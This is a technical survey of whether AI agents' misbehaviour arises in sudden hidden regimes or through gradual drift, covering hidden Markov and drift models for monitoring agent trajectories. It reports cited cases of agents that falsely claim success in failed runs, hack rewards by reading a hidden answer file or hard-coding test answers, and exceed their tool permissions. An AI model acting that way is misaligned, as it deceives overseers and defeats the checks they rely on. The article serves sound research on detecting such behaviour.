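# Hidden regimes or gradual drift in the misbehaviour of AI agents

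## The question and what each answer predicts

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as running a command or calling a tool, and using the result to choose the next one. Each round is a step, and the record of all the steps in order is a trajectory. Agents now work on tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, so they have many chances to go wrong. For example, an agent may settle on a false belief about the files it is editing, or start cheating on the tests used to grade it.

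Two broad accounts describe how an agent comes to misbehave within a run. In the first, the agent switches at some moment into a distinct condition and acts differently for as long as the condition lasts. In the second, the agent drifts off its task gradually, with no such moment. Neither the condition nor the degree of drift appears in the log. Both are what statisticians call a latent state, a variable that nobody observes directly but that affects what people can observe. Researchers therefore have to infer which account is right from the agent's actions, their results, or the computations inside the model.

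### A run that went wrong at step 2

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotates 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on command-line tasks. In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program git keeps. At step 2 it issued a command to move into that folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. By step 6 it was setting up the site in the wrong place, and it never went back to check. It wrote every page there, across sixteen steps with no error message. The mistake showed only at step 23, when the agent tried to record the finished work and git returned the message that the folder was not a repository.

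Zhao and colleagues call a problematic step an "error" and use "failure" only for the final outcome. The distinction matters because 71% of the successful runs in their data also contained at least one error, from which the agent recovered.

Misbehaviour is conduct that the people responsible for the agent did not want, such as cheating on tests or deceiving the user, whether or not the task succeeds. The agent in the wrong folder had failed by step 23, but up to then it had only made a mistake. An agent can also misbehave and still succeed at the task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, prompted a coding model to take shortcuts and labelled each attempt at a shortcut separately from its success. An agent that deletes a failing test has cheated even if another test still catches it. In 150 of their runs, the agent took a shortcut and also solved the hidden test cases. The shortcut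 was nearly always to add special answers for the visible examples to a program that worked without them.

Most studies that bear on regimes and drift measure failure, since a test suite can score it automatically, but their results have some bearing on misbehaviour. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and that 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point from which the run never recovered. So misbehaviour sometimes seems to start once a run is already lost. But a sudden loss of the task doesn't prove that the agent suddenly changed. An agent that deletes a file it will need later goes from a good chance of success to none in a single step, though it may work in exactly the same way before and after.

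### Two hypotheses and a hybrid

Under the regime hypothesis, the latent state takes one of a few discrete values, called regimes, each with its own pattern of behaviour. The number of consecutive steps the agent spends in a regime is called the dwell time.

Under the drift hypothesis, the latent state is a continuous quantity, something like distance from the task, that changes gradually. Lee (2026) argues for a version of this in *Capable but Unreliable*. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same model on the same task will sometimes call a tool that successful runs do not use. Each stray call changes the agent's context and makes another stray call more likely, and the deviations compound until the run fails.

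Nothing prevents both from being true. In the hybrid, the agent switches between regimes and also drifts within each of them.

The run in the wrong folder fits all three hypotheses fairly easily. The agent may have entered a regime at step 2, when it began working under a false belief. Or each further action based on that belief may have made recovery less likely, so that the run went gradually from recoverable at step 2 to lost at step 6. Or the agent may have switched regimes and then drifted. An explanation of a single run, given afterwards, can usually be made to fit any of these hypotheses, so it helps to write down in advance what each one predicts.

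| | Regimes | Drift | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change within a run | Sudden: one step separates two patterns of behaviour | Gradual: neighbouring steps differ only a little | Jumps, with slow movement between them |
| Time spent off course | Stretches with real edges and a typical length for each regime | Any edges depend on where an observer draws the line | Stretches with real edges, but behaviour shifts between start and end |
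| Return to normal | Can happen in one step, unless the regime has no exit | Back through the intermediate degrees, if at all | Either way |
| Comparison across runs | The same few patterns recur | Runs spread over a continuous range | The same few patterns recur, in varying degrees |

Dwell times are perhaps the least obvious of these, and work on animals shows how they can serve as evidence. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* analysed monkeys' decisions to pursue or reject a series of opportunities, comparing a model with two hidden states with a model that had none. Only the two-state model reproduced how often a monkey made the same decision many times in a row, especially in streaks of five or more.

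Whether an agent returns to normal is limited evidence for distinguishing hidden regimes from gradual drift. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' accuracy per step never recovers after a first error, and describes errors as absorbing states, or states with no exit. A hidden regime could produce this record, but so could drift with nothing to pull the agent back. Zhao and colleagues also counted many recoveries in successful runs, which makes it doubtful that errors have no exit in general.

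Misbehaviour can also recur without a hidden regime. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent meets the formal requirements of a task by a shortcut that violates its purpose. Three models each completed 20 runs of ten games of the word puzzle Wordle, with memory of the earlier games in the run and the answer left in a hidden file. The agents often needed several games to find the file, but once an agent had read it, it almost always did so again. A cheating regime would produce that pattern, but memory would too, because the agent's own record contains the location of the answer after the first time. Whether to call this a regime is partly a matter of terminology, but it would be visible in the trajectory, and explaining it would not require a hidden variable.

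Repetition across separate runs can likewise come from the task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) counted how often agents using tools exceeded their permissions. On tasks where an agent did so at least once, it did so in roughly 83 to 86% of its repeated runs. The agents may have kept entering the same state, or certain tasks may make violations more likely. The paper uses "drift" to mean the number of violations per run and does not claim that anything changed slowly. The word is common in this literature and often does not imply gradual change.

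### Why average curves cannot settle it

Suppose that 100 runs each start with a 100% chance of success, and that each drops to zero at one random step between 1 and 100, with every step equally likely. After step 25, about 25 runs have dropped to zero and 75 are still at 100%, so the average is about 75%. In general, the average after step *t* is about 1 − *t*/100, which is a straight line down to zero. Someone who saw only that line would think the runs declined steadily, even though each one dropped in a single step.

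In another 100 runs, each run's chance could fall by exactly one percentage point at every step. The average would be the same line, so no amount of further data on the average could separate the two cases.

Psychologists encountered this problem long ago when studying learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites William Estes's warning that the same mean curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. A group may seem to learn a rule gradually even though each member discovers it suddenly, at a different time.

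Lee's case for drift has the same problem. Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, for 488 pairs of model and task, and measured on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the tools in each run matched those typical of success. The average gap between successes and failures was indistinguishable from zero through the first half of the run, then reached 0.015 at three quarters of the way and 0.039 at the end. Lee concludes that failure is gradual. The figures are evidence against the idea that one wrong turn near the start decides most runs, but sudden wrong turns at scattered times would also make the average gap widen slowly.

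So only data on single runs can help answer the question, and one outcome per run is not enough. If each of the 100 runs is continued once from step 50, about half succeed whether runs jump or decline steadily. Restarting the agent several times from the same point in one run can distinguish the two cases. The restarts all succeed or all fail if runs jump, whereas about half succeed if runs decline steadily. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to real coding agents. It estimates what it calls the prefix value, which is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given point of its trajectory.

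Individual runs may support different hypotheses. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) followed ten thirsty mice as they learned the way to water in a maze. At least five changed abruptly. One of them, after about 35 minutes, suddenly began taking long direct routes to the water five times as often as before. The others improved more gradually. AI agents could also change abruptly in some runs and gradually in others, and the question would then be what proportion of runs fits each hypothesis.

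### What hangs on the answer

If agents misbehave in regimes, an observer can name each regime, estimate the step at which the agent entered it, and flag that step. At any given step the agent either has switched or hasn't, but the observer may be unsure which and must decide how sure to be before acting.

With drift, someone has to choose how far is too far. Lee's proposals for a monitor illustrate the choice. One rule would check runs three quarters of the way through and restart the third that match the usual tools least well. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. A stricter rule would restart only runs more than 10% below the average for their model and task. It would gain 13.1 percentage points per restarted run but restart only 11.7% of runs. Lee calculated both gains from existing records and did not restart any agents. The right threshold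 depends on the resources a restart uses and the harm a missed failure does, not on the drift itself. Where the concern is misbehaviour, people may disagree a good deal about that harm.

### Probability models, likelihoods and Markov chains

A probability model assigns a probability to each possible result of an observation. The jumping runs and the declining runs above are two such models. A model's likelihood is the probability it gave to the data actually observed, and comparing likelihoods is the basic way to judge which of two models the data support better.

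Suppose we restart one run eight times from step 50 and all eight restarts fail. Under steady decline, each restart fails with probability 1/2, so the likelihood is (1/2)⁸, or 1/256. Under the jump model, the run had already dropped by step 50 with probability 1/2, and in that case all eight restarts are certain to fail, so the likelihood is 1/2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 128 to 1 in favour of the jump. If four restarts had succeeded and four had failed, the jump model would have been ruled out, because it gives a mixed result zero probability.

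Real comparisons seldom give such clear results. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, studied monkey neurons whose activity, averaged over many trials, rose or fell smoothly while the animal reached a decision. They fitted a jumping model and a ramping model to the single trials, and the jumping model described 31 of 40 neurons better. Later recordings of many neurons at once, in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, support gradual change instead. So single-run data, though necessary, may not be enough to tell jumps from gradual change.

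The last notion is the Markov chain, a sequence in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) treats agents' logs in roughly this way. It reduces each step to a type of action, such as search, edit or execute, and predicts the next type from the current one.

Lee's stray tool calls form a smaller chain with only two states, on the usual path and off it. A stray call raises the chance that the next call is also stray by 22.7 percentage points, from about 18% to about 41%. Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift, but a chain that switches between two states would produce the same figure. The off-path state would also be too brief to be much of a regime, since a 41% chance of staying off the path at each call means that a run of stray calls lasts 1.7 calls on average.

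Both of these chains use states that an observer can see. A hidden Markov model expresses the regime hypothesis by using latent states instead, each with its own probabilities for the visible actions. Researchers already use these models to study animal behaviour, with states that represent different decision rules. As *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes, the animal follows one rule for a while, then another, and researchers use the model to infer from the choices alone which rule the animal was following at each point.

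## How switching models and drift models describe a trajectory

### The hidden Markov model

In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the regimes follow a Markov chain. At each step, the current regime produces an emission, which is something an observer can record, such as the type of action or a warning from a monitor.

In a hypothetical example, an agent has two regimes, normal and misbehaving. A normal agent starts misbehaving at the next step with probability 0.05, and a misbehaving agent continues with probability 0.8. A monitor raises a warning at 60% of misbehaving steps and gives false alarms at 10% of normal steps.

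| Current regime | Next step normal | Next step misbehaving | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Misbehaving | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The probabilities of moving between regimes make up the transition matrix. The others are the emission probabilities. Write *a*(*i*, *j*) for the probability of moving from regime *i* to regime *j*, and *b*(*j*, *y*) for the probability that regime *j* emits *y*. The probability of any particular sequence of regimes together with its emissions is one *a* and one *b* for each step, all multiplied together. Suppose the agent is normal just before the record begins, then misbehaves for three steps and sets off a warning at each. The probability is

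(0.05 × 0.6) × (0.8 × 0.6) × (0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.0069

But the observer sees only the warnings, so the likelihood of the record is the sum of such products over every sequence of regimes that could have produced it. There are only eight sequences for three steps, but for a hundred steps there are 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰, which is too many to list.

### Three warnings in a row

The forward recursion gives the same sum with a few multiplications per step. It relies on the fact that, in an HMM, the route by which the agent reached its present regime has no effect on what happens next. All the sequences that end in the same regime can therefore share one running total. *The posterior-Viterbi*, a paper on inferring the states of HMMs, defines this total as the probability of emitting the record so far and ending in the given state. With *y*ₜ for the emission at step *t*, the total for regime *j* is

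αₜ(*j*) = *b*(*j*, *y*ₜ) × Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(*i*) *a*(*i*, *j*)

Adding the totals for all regimes gives the likelihood of the record up to step *t*. Dividing one regime's total by that sum gives the probability that the agent is in that regime at step *t*. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the trajectory.

The calculation is easier to do by hand if it alternates between a prediction and a correction, as Hamilton (2016) does for economic recessions in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*. The example agent starts out normal, so the predicted probability of misbehaviour at step 1 is 0.05. Then a warning appears. The probability that the agent is misbehaving and triggers a warning is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the probability that it is normal and triggers one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Given the warning, the probability of misbehaviour is therefore 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095) = 0.24.

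If the agent is misbehaving at step 2, either it continued from step 1 or it has just started. The predicted probability of misbehaviour is therefore 0.24 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.05 = 0.23, and a second warning requires the same correction as before.

| Step | Predicted probability of misbehaviour | Misbehaving, with a warning | Normal, with a warning | Probability of misbehaviour after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
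| 1 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.138 | 0.077 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.319 | 0.047 | 0.87 |

The estimate rises from 0.24 to 0.87 only because the regimes persist. If the agent misbehaved at each step with probability 0.05, whatever it had done before, the estimate would be 0.24 after every warning, however many came in a row. Persistence also makes the estimate slow to fall. A step without a warning after the three warnings lowers it to 0.51, and a second lowers it to 0.26.

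Under the model with two regimes, the likelihood of the three warnings is 0.125 × 0.215 × 0.366, or about 0.0098. Each factor is the sum of the two middle figures in a row of the table. Under a model with no misbehaving regime, every warning is a false alarm, and the likelihood is 0.1³ = 0.001. The three warnings therefore favour the model with two regimes by about ten to one, if its probabilities are right.

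These figures measure an observer's uncertainty. The agent may have switched once, at step 1, while the probability rose through 0.24 and 0.64. A gradual rise in a monitor's estimate is therefore not evidence of drift.

### Revising the earlier steps

A monitor that has to act during the run can use only the record so far. Someone who reads the log afterwards can also use what came later, and statisticians call the resulting estimate a smoothed probability. It needs a second pass, from the end of the record to the beginning. Let βₜ(*i*) be the probability of everything after step *t*, given that the agent is in regime *i* at step *t*. At the last step it equals 1, and before that

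βₜ(*i*) = Σⱼ *a*(*i*, *j*) *b*(*j*, *y*ₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(*j*)

The smoothed probability of each regime is proportional to α × β. For step 1 of the example, β is 0.2425 if the agent was misbehaving and about 0.027 if it was normal, because two more warnings are much more likely if it was misbehaving. The probability of misbehaviour at step 1 rises from 0.24 after the first warning to 0.56 after the second and 0.74 after the third.

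So it can help to wait for later data before estimating a regime. Hamilton describes an index of US recessions that estimates each quarter's regime only after the following quarter's data are in. Its estimates have appeared every quarter since 2005 without revision, and they closely match the recession dates that an official committee later chose. Delay is more of a concern with an agent than with a recession index, because the agent may do a good deal of harm while its monitor waits for the next step.

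The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of regimes for a whole run. It follows the forward recursion but replaces the sum with a maximum, and at each step it stores the previous regime that gave the maximum. After the first warning, the best sequence ending in normal has probability 0.095 and the best ending in misbehaving has 0.03, so the algorithm labels step 1 normal. After the second warning, the probabilities are 0.0090 and 0.0144, so the most probable sequence now ends in misbehaving. The stored regimes lead back to misbehaving at step 1 as well, so the second warning changes that step's label.

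After the third warning, the most probable sequence is misbehaviour at every step. Its probability, computed earlier, is 0.0069, which is 70% of the total likelihood. The other 30% comes from sequences in which the agent was normal for at least one step, and the Viterbi labels leave these out. The smoothed probability is usually a better guide to whether an agent misbehaved at a particular step.

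### Estimating the probabilities

The example took its probabilities as given. With real agents, researchers have to estimate them from trajectories without observing the regimes. The standard method is the Baum-Welch algorithm.

1. Guess all the transition and emission probabilities.
2. Use the forward and backward passes to compute the smoothed probability of each regime at each step, and of each pair of regimes at neighbouring steps.
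3. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts. The new *a*(*i*, *j*) is the expected number of moves from *i* to *j* divided by the expected number of steps in *i* that have a successor. The new *b*(*j*, *y*) is the share of the expected steps in *j* at which the emission was *y*.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the likelihood stops rising.

No round can lower the likelihood, but the process may stop at a local maximum, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a very different set of probabilities would fit better. Researchers therefore run it from several starting guesses. They also need plenty of data. For example, a single round on the three-warning record would raise the probability of continuing to misbehave from 0.8 to 0.97. It would also set the chance of a warning to 1 in both regimes, because every step in the record has one. With many trajectories, researchers add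 up the expected counts from all of them before dividing.

The algorithm does not name the regimes it finds. If one has many warnings and long stretches, a person has to read the trajectories to decide whether it is misbehaviour or, say, the debugging of a difficult program. Independent labels help with that decision. When Hamilton fitted two regimes to US growth figures alone, his estimates were very close to those implied by the official recession dates. Based on those dates, average annual growth in expansions was 4.5%, and the chance that an expansion continued into the next quarter was 95%. A comparable test for agents would fit the regimes without labels and then compare them with steps that people had marked as misbehaviour.

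### When earlier observations matter directly

The emissions of an HMM are independent of one another given the regime. This independence is doubtful for agents, because an agent reads its earlier actions and their results before choosing the next action. For example, one broken file might set off the same warning three times while the agent behaves normally.

In a Markov-switching model, each observation depends on earlier observations as well as on the regime. Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane (2026), in *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families*, describe it as an HMM with autoregressive dependencies. The forward recursion stays the same, except that *b*(*j*, *y*ₜ) becomes the probability of *y*ₜ given regime *j* and the previous observation.

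If a normal agent that has just set off a warning sets off another with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the rest of the example stays the same, the probability of misbehaviour is 0.24 after one warning, 0.26 after two and 0.28 after three. The plain HMM gave 0.87 after three warnings because it treated them as separate pieces of evidence even though they had a common cause.

Economists made this kind of model popular. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, applied it to the growth of US output after the Second World War. With one earlier observation, the model is

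*y*ₜ = *m*(*s*ₜ) + φ [*y*ₜ₋₁ − *m*(*s*ₜ₋₁)] + εₜ

Here *y*ₜ is growth in quarter *t*, *s*ₜ is the regime, *m* is average growth in that regime, and εₜ is random noise. The number φ is the share of the last quarter's deviation from average that carries over. The estimates showed that growth switched repeatedly between positive and negative, and that a typical recession permanently lowered output by 3%.

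In this version, average growth jumps as soon as the regime changes. MATILDA's *Markov-switching autoregressive model*, a page of teaching material, gives a common alternative, in which each regime has its own constant *c* and its own φ:

*y*ₜ = *c*(*s*ₜ) + φ(*s*ₜ) *y*ₜ₋₁ + σ(*s*ₜ) εₜ

where σ sets the size of the noise. Suppose *y* is a warning score, φ is 0.5 in both regimes, and *c* is 1 for normal and 3 for misbehaving. The score then settles around 2 in the normal regime and around 6 in the misbehaving one. When the agent switches, the expected score goes from 2 to 4, then 5, then 5.5. The switch was instantaneous, but the log shows a gradual climb. A smooth record in a single run does not rule out regimes, then, if earlier observations have their own effect on later ones.

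Hulsman and colleagues assume that the regimes do not depend on past observations. This assumption is a limitation for agents, because an agent may start cheating after, and because, it has found a file with the answers. Hamilton shows how to relax the assumption by letting the transition probabilities depend on anything already observed. The forward recursion still works, with a different transition matrix at each step.

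### How long a regime lasts

The example agent leaves the misbehaving regime with probability 0.2 at every step, however long it has been there. To stay for exactly *r* steps it must continue *r* − 1 times and then leave, so the dwell time has the distribution

*d*(*r*) = 0.8^(*r* − 1) × 0.2

The dwell time follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/0.2, or 5 steps. The most likely dwell time is one step, with probability 0.2, and each longer one is less likely than the one before: 0.16 for two steps, 0.128 for three. About 11% of stretches last more than ten steps. Changing the exit probability changes the mean, but one step remains the most likely dwell time. This is true of every regime in every HMM, except a regime with no exit, which lasts until the run ends.

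Geometric dwell times can distort results. *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (Hoover, Kashlak and Heo, 2026) discusses an HMM of children's brain activity recorded overnight. The model's most probable sequence of states switched between sleep and waking considerably more often than a technician's labels did, and the researchers who fitted it attributed the extra switching to the geometric dwell times. A simpler remedy is to favour persistence when estimating the transition matrix, as *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2010) does with a "sticky" prior. Regimes then last longer on average, but their dwell times are still geometric.

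A hidden semi-Markov model (HSMM) gives each regime a dwell-time distribution of any shape. When the agent enters a regime, the model draws a dwell time from that distribution. The agent stays for that number of steps, then moves to a different regime. The probability of a sequence of regimes is therefore a product with two factors for each stretch in a regime, the probability of its dwell time and the probability of the regime that follows. The run may end before the last regime does, so the factor for the last stretch is the probability of staying at least as long as observed.

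To see the difference, suppose that misbehaviour lasts four, five or six steps, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The mean is still 5. The chance of leaving, given that the regime has lasted so far, is *d*(*r*) divided by the probability of a dwell time of at least *r*:

| Steps in the regime | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving, HMM | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of leaving, HSMM | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1 |

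If an operator catches the agent in its second step of misbehaviour, the HSMM predicts at least two more steps of it, while the HMM gives a 20% chance that the misbehaviour is already over.

An HSMM is needed when stretches in a regime have a typical length well above one step, or when the chance of leaving a regime changes with the time already spent in it. An example would be an agent that retries a failing command a fixed number of times before giving up. An HMM is enough when short stretches are the most common, or when the analyst only needs to know which regime the agent is in and the emissions make that clear.

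The extra flexibility requires more computation. The forward recursion must include every possible dwell time at every step, so in the worst case the work grows with the square of the trajectory's length. For a trajectory of 200 steps, that means about 20,000 combinations of step and dwell time for each regime. Hoover and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the HSMM as a larger HMM. In the example, six substates would replace the misbehaving regime, one for each step spent in it. All six have the same emission probabilities, but each has its own probability of leaving the regime. This makes the computing time proportional to the trajectory's length again, without adding parameters.

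Neither version needs much computation for trajectories of a few hundred steps. A shortage of data is the more serious problem. An HMM has one parameter for the persistence of a regime, while a free-form distribution over dwell times of up to 20 steps has 19. If most runs contain at most one stretch of misbehaviour, estimating those 19 parameters takes many runs.

### Drift as a continuous quantity

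Models of drift replace the regime with a number. Let *x*ₜ be the agent's distance from its task at step *t*, with zero meaning fully on task. The simplest model is the random walk:

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

where *e*ₜ is a small random change with mean zero and variance *q*. Nothing pulls the agent back, so deviations accumulate. If *q* is 1, the typical distance from the task is about 1 after one step and 10 after a hundred, since it grows with the square root of the number of steps. Adding a constant to the equation pushes the agent steadily in one direction.

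In a mean-reverting process, something does pull the agent back:

*x*ₜ = *A* *x*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ, with *A* between 0 and 1

If *A* is 0.75, any deviation shrinks by a quarter at each step on average, and halves in under two and a half steps. The typical distance levels off at about 1.5, however long the run is. A coding agent that rereads its instructions or runs its tests regularly might behave like this.

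Deviations grow when *A* is above 1. At 1.1, a deviation of 1 becomes 2.6 after ten steps. This case most closely matches Lee's account of agent failure, in which each stray tool call makes another more likely. All these are special cases of what Fox and colleagues call a linear state-space model, in which the hidden *x* follows such an equation. An observer records *y*ₜ = *C* *x*ₜ + *w*ₜ, where *C* is a scaling factor and *w*ₜ is measurement noise.

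A drift model can also produce the yes-or-no warnings of the earlier example if a logistic curve turns *x* into the probability of a warning, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The scale of *x* is shifted here so that an agent on task sits at −2.2, where warnings appear at 10% of steps. They appear at 60% of steps when *x* reaches 0.4, a distance of 2.6. A random walk whose changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 needs about 170 steps before its typical distance from the start is 2.6, while a steady push of 0.1 per step covers that distance in 26 steps. Either way, the agent passes through intermediate warning rates such as 20%, 30% and 40%, whereas the HMM has only two rates, 10% and 60%.

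### Tracking drift with a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter does for drift models what the forward recursion does for HMMs. It keeps a best estimate of *x* and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Take *C* as 1 and call the variance of the measurement noise *r*. At each step the filter first predicts:

predicted value *m* = *A* × previous estimate

predicted variance *V* = *A*² × previous variance + *q*

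When the observation *y* arrives, the filter corrects the prediction by a fraction *K* of the surprise:

*K* = *V* / (*V* + *r*)

new estimate = *m* + *K*(*y* − *m*)

new variance = (1 − *K*) *V*

*K* is close to 1 when the measurements are precise and close to 0 when they are noisy. Suppose a monitor scores each step for distance from the task, with *q* = 1 and *r* = 4, and the agent starts at exactly zero. The first score is 4. The predicted variance is 1, so *K* is 1/5 and the estimate moves from 0 to 0.8. The next two scores are also 4, and then the monitor gives no score for five steps.

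| Step | Score | Estimate, random walk | Estimate, mean-reverting (*A* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 8 | none since step 3 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The random walk and mean-reverting models differ little while the scores are coming in, but their forecasts differ greatly. Under the random walk, the best forecast is that the agent stays where it is, with growing uncertainty. The mean-reverting model predicts that the agent will be nearly back on task by step 8.

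The filter also gives the likelihood of the whole record. Before each score arrives, the model assigns it a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *V* + *r*, and the likelihood is the product of the densities at the observed scores. Researchers can use it to compare a drift model with a switching model on the same trajectories. The filter is exact only when the equations are linear and the noise is normal, so yes-or-no warnings need an approximation or a simulation.

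Mean reversion and switching are closely related. Hamilton shows that the level of a process with two regimes follows a mean-reverting equation, whose coefficient is the probability of staying in a regime minus the probability of entering it from the other. For the example agent, the coefficient is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so on average its spells of misbehaviour fade at the same rate as the drifting agent's misbehaviour in the table.

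The two models' estimates respond differently to extreme observations. The Kalman correction is proportional to the gap between the observed and predicted scores, so a first score of 40 would move the estimate ten times as far as a score of 4. With two regimes, an extreme score can at most make an observer certain that the agent is in the misbehaving regime, so the estimated level can't go beyond that regime's average.

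### Drift within regimes

A switching linear dynamical system combines the two ideas and gives the hybrid hypothesis a precise form. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, set it out with a regime *z*ₜ that follows a Markov chain, as in an HMM, and a continuous state *x*ₜ whose equation depends on the regime:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*z*ₜ₊₁) *x*ₜ + *b*(*z*ₜ₊₁) + noise

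*y*ₜ = *C* *x*ₜ + *d* + noise

With only one regime, this model is an ordinary drift model. If observers can see *x* directly, it is a Markov-switching autoregression. If *A* is zero, so that *x* does not depend directly on its previous value, it reduces to an HMM.

Suppose a normal agent returns towards its task with *A* = 0.75, while a misbehaving agent moves away by 0.5 per step on average. The switch into misbehaviour changes the direction of travel without a sudden jump in distance, and ten steps later the agent is about five units further out. When the regime ends, the distance shrinks to 3.75 and then 2.8, and is still above 1 after five steps. An observer might reasonably conclude that the agent was still misbehaving for several steps after it had switched back.

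In this model, the agent's distance from the task does not affect when it switches. In the "recurrent" version, Linderman and colleagues make the transition probabilities depend on *x* through a logistic curve. If the chance of switching to misbehaviour is 1/(1 + e^(4 − *x*)), it is about 2% for an agent on task, 12% at a distance of 2 and 50% at a distance of 4. Because drift makes switching more likely, preventing the drift would prevent most of the switches, which it would not do if switching were independent of distance.

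Linderman and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data in which a point travels around an oval track and the regime changes at particular places on it. The recurrent model recovered the regimes from 10,000 time steps and generated new laps much like those in the data. The ordinary switching model generated paths that looked nothing like laps, because its dwell times were geometric and did not depend on position. *Bayesian Inference in Recurrent Explicit Duration Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) adds explicit dwell times, as in an HSMM, and these can also depend on the continuous state.

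These models are harder to fit than the ones they combine. In an HMM, all sequences that end in the same regime can share a running total. Here each sequence of regimes leads to a different distribution for *x*, so an exact calculation needs a separate Kalman filter for each, and two regimes over 50 steps allow about 10¹⁵ sequences. Researchers therefore use approximations. Fox and colleagues draw a random path for *x* given the regimes, then regimes given that path, then the parameters, and repeat this many times. *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (2023), which treats a more general version with nonlinear equations, notes that recent work uses variational inference, which approximates the true distribution with a simpler one. Such methods give approximate likelihoods, so a hybrid's narrow win over a plain HMM or a plain drift model is somewhat suspect.

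Faleh, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling*, explain how to fit a similar hybrid to psychological data. They warn against using it to search for unknown states, because it is so flexible that every parameter can differ between states. They want researchers to specify from theory, before fitting, what each state should look like. In one application they describe, a state represented students' intention to leave university, and students dropped out, on average, six measurements after the model placed them in it. For agents, the equivalent would be to write down what a cheating regime should look like before fitting the model.

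### What each model assumes

| Model | How change happens | What carries over from the past | How the agent recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMM | Jumps between regimes | The current regime only | In one step, with the same chance however long the regime has lasted |
| Markov-switching model | Jumps between regimes, though the record may adjust slowly | The current regime and recent observations | The regime ends in one step, but the record may take longer to return to normal |
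| HSMM | Jumps between regimes | The current regime and the time already spent in it | In one step, with a chance that can rise or fall over time |
| Random walk | Small random changes that accumulate | The current distance from the task, in full | Only by chance |
| Mean-reverting process | Small random changes with a pull towards the task | A fixed fraction of the current distance | Gradually, as the normal course of events |
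| Switching linear dynamical system | Jumps between regimes, with drift inside each | The current regime and distance | The regime can end in one step, and the distance then shrinks if the new regime has a pull towards the task |
| Recurrent version | The same, but distance affects the chance of a jump | The current regime and distance | The same, but the chance of leaving a regime depends on distance |

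## Why regimes and drift are hard to tell apart in data

Fitting a hidden Markov model (HMM) to agent trajectories always produces regimes, each with a typical dwell time, while fitting a drift model to the same trajectories produces a slowly moving curve. The choice of model determines the form of the result, so neither result shows whether the agent actually switched between regimes or drifted.

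Fitted regimes mean little unless the data single out one setting of the model's parameters and the regimes describe the agent better than drift does. Mathematicians have largely worked out when data single out one setting. Comparing regimes with drift is a practical problem, and most of what statisticians know about its pitfalls comes from studies of animals, economies and simulated data. None of these studies measured failure or misbehaviour in AI agents.

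### Identifiability up to renaming

A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. With P(θ) for the distribution under the setting θ, the condition is

θ ≠ θ′ implies P(θ) ≠ P(θ′)

No HMM meets this condition strictly. If we swap the names of the normal and misbehaving regimes in the earlier example, along with all their probabilities, every record keeps the same likelihood. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) call this "label swapping" in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. Four regimes can be ordered in 24 ways, so there are always at least 24 equally good settings. This is harmless because a person has to name the regimes anyway, so statisticians require identifiability only up to renaming.

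Some failures are more serious because no amount of data can fix them. The example agent misbehaves at 20% of steps in the long run, and its monitor raises warnings at 20% of steps. Suppose that it misbehaved at a random 20% of steps, whatever it had done before. Each step would then have a 20% chance of a warning, independent of the other steps. The same would be true of an agent that misbehaved at a random half of its steps if the monitor flagged 30% of misbehaving steps and 10% of normal ones, so the warnings could not be used to tell the two agents apart.

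Such cases are exceptions. Allman and colleagues prove that HMMs are generically identifiable, which means that the problem settings have measure zero: a setting drawn at random would almost never be one of them. For *r* regimes and κ possible emissions, the distribution of 2*k* + 1 consecutive observations generically determines every parameter, up to renaming, if

(*k* + κ − 1)! / (*k*! (κ − 1)!) ≥ *r*

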